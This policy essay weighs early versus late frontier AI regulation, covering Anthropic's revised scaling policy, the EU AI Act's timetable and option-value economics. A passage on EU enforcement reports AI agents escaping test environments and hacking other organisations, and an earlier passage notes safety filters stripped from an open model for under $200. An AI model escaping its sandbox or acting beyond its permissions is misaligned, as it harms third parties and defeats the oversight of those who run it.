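Casper and colleagues overstate their case elsewhere. They call their fifteen measures "fully risk-agnostic", but an outside assessor has to decide which risks to look for and which tests to use, and the blackmail experiments show how a reasonable choice can mislead. One of the measures would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which comes close to setting a standard of conduct. Casper and colleagues also reject the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. This overlooks auditors and registry staff, who will defend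 their jobs whatever the information shows.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and object that five of the seventeen authors, including a vice-president of Meta, had company ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose. The omission was a fault and gives readers a reason to check the argument, but it does not refute it. The 2025 article listed such ties. The tobacco comparison is loose because doctors had shown by the mid-1960s that smoking causes lung cancer, while the worst harms people fear from frontier AI have not happened. AI Frontiers calls the parallel informative but adds that some leading figures in AI do draw attention to its risks.

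What survives is an argument about particular duties: poor evidence counts against licensing, but not against published frameworks or incident reports.

### Laws for models that did not yet exist

Some commentators who take the risks seriously still think the campaign for frontier AI law began too soon. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the campaign's supporters were trying to regulate "technologies that do not yet exist", such as models that could assist large cyberattacks or deceive their users and escape their control. His objection was political, and he did not doubt the evidence for these risks.

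To win support for strict rules, campaigners had to describe frightening possibilities, and their qualifications got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came away more worried about AI-designed pathogens than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the current biological risk was limited, the campaigners lost credibility they would need for better-founded warnings. Timing made matters worse, because companies notice new paperwork at once, while a disaster that a law may prevent years later goes unnoticed. Leicht thought the fight over SB 1047 in California had left behind an organised opposition that would mobilise faster next time. He would have put the effort into government AI safety institutes, which build expertise and make fewer enemies.

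Karnofsky replies that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He recommends starting with rough practices and revising them, much as companies release early versions of their products. Because statutes are harder to revise than products, he prefers laws that require certain general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. He also suggests institutes whose powers are limited at first, which is close to what Leicht wanted.

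Winter and Bullock take a similar middle position with more urgency. They oppose strict rules for now but want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate, since recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They argue that if this work starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. They expect the policies they favour to impose negligible burdens on AI companies. This may be optimistic, because a government needs information from the companies to prepare, and somebody has to collect and protect it.

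A different answer is that AI is already causing harm. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* points to fake audio of a candidate in the 2023 Slovak elections and to courts that have ruled against opaque welfare systems. It presents the EU's AI Act as an early but flexible law that, for example, lets companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. These cases justify rules on fake media and automated decisions, but they do little to show that a law on the most capable models was timely, because the harm did not depend on such models.

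Some parts of Leicht's objection have held up better than others. By early 2026 criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyber operations, so one of his hypothetical examples was becoming a current problem within little more than a year. His point about credibility still stands, and so does the risk that a law drafted in 2024 would have relied on the wrong tests or covered the wrong models. He conceded that his case is weaker if dangers arrive in jumps, with no smaller accidents as a warning. The forecasting record suggests that legislators who wait for a warning should expect less time to act on it than most experts would have predicted in 2024, though it does not prove that dangers will arrive in jumps.

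## The power problem: the risk of legislating too late

Legislators who wait for better evidence may be less able to act on it when it arrives. In the meantime, people come to rely on the technology, AI companies and their investors gain political influence, and companies' voluntary safety practices begin to look sufficient, all of which make later regulation more difficult. Some companies also take irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, which can leave nothing for a later law to control.

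### Customers who depend on AI

Anderljung and Korinek (2024) note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in under two months. More than a billion people now use AI, and some companies have built it into daily work. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, has made Anthropic's model Claude available to all of its more than 276,000 employees, according to Anthropic (2026). By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026.

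Governments are also customers of AI companies. When the Pentagon was putting pressure on Anthropic in early 2026, a defence official said the two sides were still talking because "we need them and we need them now" (Engadget, *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*).

Dependence on AI obstructs some laws more than others. A duty to report incidents would take nothing away from KPMG's staff, but an order to withdraw Claude would interrupt their work, and many of them would complain. Customers can often reduce the disruption by switching to another company's model, but that doesn't help if all the leading models share the same danger.

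### Political money

In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. The network wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

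More people now have a financial interest in how AI is regulated. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so ordinary investors can lose money if a new rule cuts its profits. Companies also defend laws their businesses have grown around, as internet firms have done with Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields them from liability for what users post.

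A company that supports regulation may still want a version that suits it. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Legislators who act late may therefore pass a law easily, but one that the largest companies helped to write.

### Voluntary practice as a ceiling

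Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks in writing their own rules. Copying existing practice makes a law easier to pass, because companies can hardly call it unworkable. Copying also lets companies argue that they already do everything a responsible developer should.

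Existing practice sets a low standard. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic came first with a C+. The reviewers found the familiar lack of numerical limits and independent audits, and some frameworks didn't make clear who had authority to make decisions. These specific gaps are more informative than the grades, because the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

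Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could make this low standard the legal maximum if Congress required only what companies already do and barred states from asking for more. Anthropic's position on preemption has hardened. In October 2024 it said that federal regulation could preempt state regulation. In its 2026 policy framework, it opposes preemption unless Congress first passes a rigorous federal regime. Lotz reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

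So far, the risk that an early law will limit later ones has mostly not materialized. California's legislature passed a transparency law in 2025 and still added auditing laws a year later.

### Acts nobody can undo

Even limited sharing of a model's weights can be as hard to reverse as full publication. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the longer paper behind Anderljung and Korinek's article, describes how Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA and the output of an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. They took their model offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code stayed public.

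Safeguards are often easy to remove once a model's weights are released. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for under $200. Thieves can also take weights before release, so waiting to require good security carries a similar risk.

New abilities now reach downloadable models soon after they appear in closed ones. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues noted that other researchers took about two years to reproduce and publish AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks, and few legislatures could draft and pass a law in that time.

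Open release has benefits that make this a hard case. The French company Mistral told Axios that open models allow independent scrutiny and act as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Anderljung and colleagues also call open release an important public good and want restraint only for the most capable models. Release can't be undone, which justifies early rules on publishing and securing dangerous weights but does little to settle when to require audits of models that stay on a company's own computers.

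### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

Voluntary safeguards can weaken while legislators wait. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026.

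The old commitment already had an escape clause. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, trace its history. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The 2026 version kept existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop theft by governments.

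Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company could not meet the highest security standard alone, as the research organisation RAND had described meeting it as "currently not possible". An executive also told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

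Critics replied that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. Engadget reported that Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, liked the new emphasis on public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. The July 2026 safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause.

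*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) defends the change, which Karnofsky led. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but changed their minds, mainly because it requires regular risk reports and because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also noticed that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. But they think Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was, and that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for a law to solve it.

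Anthropic later asked for a law. It also slowed down without a pledge. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

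Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company can act carefully without a legal duty to do so. It is weaker evidence that legislators can rely on companies to act this way, because Anthropic decided for itself when to stop, for how long, and what would count as enough improvement. Legislators choosing between a law now and a law in two years cannot assume that today's voluntary safeguards will last until then.

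### The 2023 case for acting early

Anderljung and colleagues make one of the most complete arguments for regulating frontier AI before it causes serious harm. Their paper has 24 authors, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorses every claim.

The paper's argument starts from the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered that asking it to think step by step made it much better at solving problems. A dangerous ability could also go unnoticed until after release. The developer's safeguards might then fail, because users keep finding ways round them, and the model might spread through copying, theft or open release to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach. If all this happens, a law that applies only after someone has shown harm will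 come too late. The paper therefore called for safety standards, more information for regulators, and enforcement that might include licences.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute and that existing models did not yet seem to pose severe risks, but called it prudent to assume that the next generation might. This assumption was somewhat early, since Anthropic first activated its stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, and then as a precaution. A licensing system created in 2023 would probably have spent its first two years examining models that did not pose the severe risks the paper described.

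An earlier statute might also have tested for the wrong things. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay that discusses the Collingridge dilemma, Amodei says his company has seen this problem in its own framework. When it fixed safety requirements in advance, it was likely to spend 95 per cent of the effort on trivial ones and leave some of the biggest risks off the list. A statute with the same faults would have been harder to correct.

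Anderljung and Korinek partly answered this objection by saying when their proposed rules should change. If AI turned out to be less risky than expected, governments should reduce the burden, and if progress slowed, they could wait for harms to appear before responding. Progress has not slowed, so the second condition has not been met.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". The company noted that the best AI score on a test of real software problems had risen from about 2 per cent to 49 per cent in a year. Anthropic described safety frameworks as a prototype for regulation. It asked for laws that would require companies to publish their frameworks, allow companies' statements to be verified, and reward better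 safety practices. It preferred federal law, with state law as a backstop.

The deadline fell at the end of April 2026. By then California and New York had passed transparency laws, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect, although the European Commission could not yet enforce them with fines. Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and its 2026 bills were still proposals. Governments in several places had therefore met the request for published frameworks, but they had done much less about verification or strengthening weak frameworks.

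Anthropic had asked for less than its 2024 paper suggested. Amodei says the company focused on transparency in 2025 because the risks were still too unclear to target precisely and little else seemed politically possible. He thinks the evidence became undeniable with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April 2026 whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and banks. Anthropic now wants outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, modelled on aircraft safety. Amodei judged that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

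The eighteen-month deadline was a fairly accurate forecast of the danger from cyberattacks, less clearly so for biological weapons, and too pessimistic about politics. After the deadline had passed, Amodei wrote of a "unique window of opportunity" because policymakers had become unusually open to action. The chance to prevent a risk before it appears can end just as a chance to pass a law arises, and often the same event causes both.

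### Britain waits for understanding to mature

The British government made waiting an explicit policy. In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it gave existing regulators five principles to apply and proposed no new AI law, arguing that rigid rules could hold back innovation and soon be out of date. In its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, it accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured".

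Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but no bill followed. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for one, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement.

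Britain learned more about frontier models while it waited to legislate. In 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test them. By 2024 the institute had found that several models answered biology and chemistry questions about as well as experts with doctorates. But ministers had never said what finding would show that understanding had matured.

The government's 2024 response came closest to setting a test for when to legislate. The government would consider binding rules if it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, if existing legal powers were inadequate, and if it could reduce the risks without unduly harming innovation. These conditions are sensible, but the government set no measurements or date for them and did not appoint an independent body to decide whether they had been met. The companies'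 retreat from their pause pledges seems to satisfy the condition about voluntary measures, but it did not trigger any government action.

By 2026 the reason for waiting had also changed from a lack of knowledge to a lack of international agreement. One argument for waiting for agreement is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British law could do little about models that companies build and sell elsewhere. But an agreement depends on other governments, so British ministers can no longer end the wait by learning more.

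Under its old framework, Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of the company's thresholds, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead the results were ambiguous. A useful test for legislation therefore also needs to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has passed it.

### Laws that came late and worked

American car safety is a good counterexample to the power problem. By 1966 Americans had more than 90 million motor vehicles, General Motors was the country's largest company, and about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Manufacturers had long blamed drivers. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he blamed the design of the cars. General Motors had private detectives investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a Senate hearing. That September President Johnson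 signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set compulsory safety standards for new cars.

Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 by the early 2010s. The Act was not the only cause, since better roads, medical care and laws against drunk driving also contributed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, over half of them through seat belts. That figure includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers installed before the law required it.

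The Act came too late to help the people who had died in the decades before 1966, but it still worked, partly because the remedy was cheap. Manufacturers could add belts and safer steering columns without anyone rebuilding roads or towns, and unsafe old cars gradually wore out. Where the industry resisted, the delay was much longer. Regulators first proposed automatic crash protection in 1969, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new passenger cars until the 1998 models.

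As with seat belts, a legislature can require outside testing for the next AI model even if the law came too late for the last one. Published weights are different because they do not wear out, though they become less useful as better models appear.

Recent votes on data centres also suggest that a rich industry can lose. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry on nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The votes came during an enormous investment boom, when the industry's political influence should have been strong.

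The votes are less direct evidence about frontier AI law. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution, which residents can see for themselves, rather than what the models might do. Amodei thinks the hostility is largely an outlet for wider economic fears. Voters were also mostly restricting buildings that did not yet exist, which is much easier than closing ones that people already rely on.

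## The pacing problem: does law fall behind technology?

Making a law takes time, so legislators can be too late even when they know what to do and have the votes. People cite the pacing problem, the claim that law falls behind technology, both as a reason to regulate AI at once and as a reason not to regulate it at all. The European Union's AI Act is a good case for checking the claim because each stage has a date. The Act took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforcement against frontier developers.

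### From railroads to AI

The complaint that law falls behind technology is much older than AI. Larry Downes, a business consultant trained as a lawyer, opened his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* with a late nineteenth-century dispute over railroad freight charges, in which the lawyer Brooks Adams argued before the US Supreme Court that the law had to adapt to new technology or eventually collapse (Selby, 2010). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* quotes Downes's own version, that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes trusted markets more than regulators, and instead of faster regulation he wanted governments to give people a few protections online and otherwise leave the internet alone.

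Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, concludes instead that governments need new legal tools. He blames legislators for writing laws as if technology would stand still, and argues that legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower. In the Microsoft antitrust case, for example, the appeals court remarked that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

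Marchant's evidence is much better on technology than on law. He gives figures for the growth of patents, DNA data and internet hosts, but for the law he relies on examples and expert opinion, and he acknowledges a dispute over how far rulemaking has slowed. Some of his examples also have little to do with how fast technology changes. In 1958, when people thought few substances caused cancer in animals, Congress banned any food additive that did. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, yet Congress did not change the rule until 1996. It had decades to act, so the problem was an entrenched rule rather than the pace of science.

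Winter and Bullock apply the pacing problem to AI and add that governments are likely to react late partly because people underestimate exponential growth. For example, the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year.

### Speed without ignorance, and ignorance without speed

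The pacing problem is about how fast law moves relative to technology, while the Collingridge dilemma is about what people know, and what they can still change, at different points in a technology's life. Either can occur without the other. Cars spread slowly enough for legislatures to keep up, but in the early years nobody knew what damage to legislate against. The harm from apps that use AI to undress people in photographs was obvious from the start, and developers could have blocked it, so legislators mainly needed to act quickly.

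The remedies differ too. Faster procedures help with a pacing problem, but they can make the information problem worse by letting legislators act before they understand what they are regulating.

### Where five years went

EU laws of this kind begin with a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which consists of national ministers, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

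Ministers had noticed this gap a year before the release of ChatGPT, which is often said to have exposed it. A Council draft of November 2021 already dealt with general-purpose AI. The Council's agreed position, adopted a week after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, left the Commission to work out the details later. ChatGPT made the question urgent, and in June 2023 the Parliament added duties covering the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation instead, but in December 2023 the negotiators settled on binding rules.

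| Stage | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | November 2021, 7 months after the proposal | Before the April 2021 proposal |
| Drafting and negotiation | 24 months, to December 2023 | 32 months, to December 2023 |
| Enactment | 8 months, to August 2024 | The same 8 months |
| Writing standards | Code of practice due May 2025, ready in July 2025 | Technical standards due April 2025, delivered late |
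| Duties begin | August 2025 | First planned for August 2026 and August 2027, now December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Enforcement begins | August 2026 | When the duties begin |

For general-purpose models, the whole process took about 63 months from the Commission's proposal. Drafting and negotiation took 24 of those months. Legislators deliberately gave another 24 months' notice, so more than a third of the apparent lag was a policy choice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that companies had a year to prepare after the Act entered into force, then a second year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not yet investigate, order corrections or impose fines.

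The negotiators agreed on rules for such models only about a year after ChatGPT's release, partly because they could add the rules to an existing bill. California was faster, passing SB 53 in less than nine months, although the earlier arguments over SB 1047 had made this easier.

### The high-risk rules slip

The Act's high-risk requirements are broad, and companies rely on technical standards to find out how to meet them. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Several countries were also late to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements.

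The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments signed on 8 July. It postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed ones. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the package came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline it postponed.

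A later start date also has a lasting effect on the law's coverage. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, and companies can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption, a small example of how the pacing problem can lead to the power problem.

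The EU acted quickly on one point in the same package. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Legislators responded by adding a ban on AI systems that make such images without consent, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. Legislators already had a bill in progress, the harm was obvious, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the practice.

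### The first enforcement

The postponement did not affect the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission said beforehand that it would prefer to start with technical discussions and use these powers where discussions were not enough.

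The first serious case arose almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents gained access to three organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them inadequate and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027.

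Legal powers are of limited use without people to exercise them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. This kind of lag can continue for years after enforcement officially begins.

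### How fast is the technology?

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These releases came about five months apart on average, even leaving out several others in between. At that rate, a company releases two new models during a one-year notice period and about twelve between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement.

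This comparison makes the law look hopelessly slow, but most releases don't require any change in the law. A duty to test for dangerous abilities applies to a new model in the same way as to the last one. The release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, mattered more, because the model could use extra computing power while answering, and the Act identifies the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them. (The Commission can update this measure without a new act.)

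Rapid releases can even make up for some of a law's lateness, because customers replace AI models much faster than they replace cars. General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, but by then most customers will probably have moved to newer models, which had to comply from the start.

### Mismatches rather than a race

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to describing law and technology as being in a race, because this treats each as a single thing whose progress can be measured. A new technology such as the electric can opener needs no new law. Legal problems arise when a technology lets people do something new that existing rules handle badly, and she distinguishes four ways this happens. The new activity may need its own law, as with the undressing apps. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. A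 rule may cover too much or too little, like the Audio Home Recording Act, which left out personal computers. Or the assumption behind a rule may no longer hold, as with the ban on additives that cause cancer.

The dispute over the escaped agents is about how an existing rule applies. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts a company's internal testing outside the Commission's authority. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. If these lawyers are right, passing the same Act two years earlier would not have helped, because the gap is in its wording. A court can resolve the uncertainty, and legislators can amend the exemption if they dislike the ruling.

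This account is more useful than the general claim that law is slow, because it identifies what needs fixing and who could fix it. Speed still matters, though, because if new mismatches appear faster than courts and legislatures can deal with them, the backlog will grow, and people will reasonably call that a lag. Bennett Moses accepts that the metaphor has some insight. She doubts that careful drafting alone can solve the problem, and looks to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep the rules working.

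### The law that already exists

A second objection is that existing law already applies to new technologies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the common law, the general rules that judges have developed on matters such as negligence and fraud, can govern them. He sees a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people first marvel at a technology, then fear it, and then legislators pass laws that protect established companies and soon break down. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield is also confident that law can keep up with technology, and thinks it is often far ahead.

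Existing law has sometimes been quick. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, using privacy rules that had applied since 2018. OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy and restored it about a month later after making changes. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice its chatbot had given a customer about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

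In both cases, though, the authorities were dealing with ordinary wrongs that had identifiable victims. Liability law usually applies after harm has occurred, when a victim can show who caused it, and it deters a company less if the damage could exceed the company's assets. American hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, which fits poorly if an AI agent did so against its developer's wishes. And no general rule of negligence requires a company to publish a safety framework or report a near miss. Existing law therefore weakens the case for new rules on false advertising or faulty advice more than it weakens the case for disclosure duties on frontier developers.

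### Who sets the pace

Talk of a race can also make technological change sound like something nobody decides. Marchant mentions slowing science down as one way to close the gap, but dismisses it as highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value. That prediction may be sound, but it is about what people will choose. AI companies set their own release dates and can change them, as Anthropic showed when it delayed training its next model. Governments also chose to give two years' notice in the AI Act.

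*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* takes the moderate position that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. It also warns against assuming that fast-moving technology will free people from government, because governments use new technologies to extend their powers.

### What follows from a lag

A long lag is a good reason to start early. If the EU's timetable is typical, a government that begins drafting when a danger appears will be able to enforce its law about five years later. California moved faster, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, twelve months after it was introduced. At either pace, legislators have to begin before they have all the evidence they would like. But the lag is not a reason to choose any particular duty, and legislators who hurry can end up regulating the wrong thing.

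Late laws can still be useful. The car safety standards of the 1960s came decades late and still saved lives. So even if law always lags behind technology, it doesn't follow that governments should rely on voluntary standards and guidance instead. Voluntary standards can also fall behind. Standards bodies, not legislators, produced the late technical standards in Europe.

A lag also matters more when a duty requires more technical detail. A rule that companies must report serious incidents remains useful when models change, whereas a prescribed test may be out of date before it takes effect. The AI Act's requirements that needed detailed technical standards were delayed by a year or more. Its duties on general-purpose models, which companies could meet by following a code of practice, began on schedule, even though the code was about ten weeks late.

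## The option value of waiting

Slow lawmaking is a reason to start early, but a decision that is hard to reverse can be worth postponing even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. Economists call the gain from postponing it the option value of waiting. They first studied when this gain justifies delaying land development and business investment, and later applied the idea to environmental policy and lawmaking.

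### Wild land and widget factories

Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop a tract of wild land. It can delay development, but it can't restore the wilderness after developing the land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a planner who compares only expected costs and benefits will develop too readily, because this comparison leaves out what the planner might learn by waiting. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

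Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. It is the part of the value of waiting that exists only because information will arrive during the wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of preserving and of developing the land, and E means the expected value. The first term is what the planner expects to get by choosing after the news arrives, and the second is what the planner gets by choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore the news. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk.

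Michael Hanemann later interpreted quasi-option value as the value of information to a planner who has not yet developed the land. If biologists find a medicinal plant there, the discovery is of little use once builders have cleared the site. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Irreversibility does not rule out acting now. Arrow and Fisher wrote that its effect is "to reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against costs". *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes this passage against a critic.

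Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the business version of the theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company's opportunity to invest, which it is free to decline, is much like an option to buy shares at a fixed price, and economists call it a real option. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks one of the book's examples. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year, which sells for 200. Next year the price will move to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of 600. If the company waits, it gives up the first year's sales but builds only if the price rises, which increases the expected profit to 773. The company should therefore wait, even though it would expect a profit from building now.

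Dixit and Pindyck's option value for the factory is 173, the difference between waiting for the news, worth 773, and building now, worth 600. The quasi-option value is 227, the difference between waiting for the news and committing to build next year whatever happens, which is worth about 545. Fisher thought in 1997 that the two measures were equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that they generally differ. A decision-maker who confuses them could overstate the advantage of delay.

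### A law and a harm can both be irreversible

A law resembles the factory in some ways, since companies cannot recover what they spent complying with it, even if legislators repeal it. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* describes irreversibility as a structural feature of regulation. It cites an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that agencies had never updated 67.4 per cent of US regulations. The figure is weak evidence, because some of those rules may not have needed updating. Legislators can also sometimes change rules quickly, as the European Union did when it postponed its high-risk AI rules within two years of enacting them.

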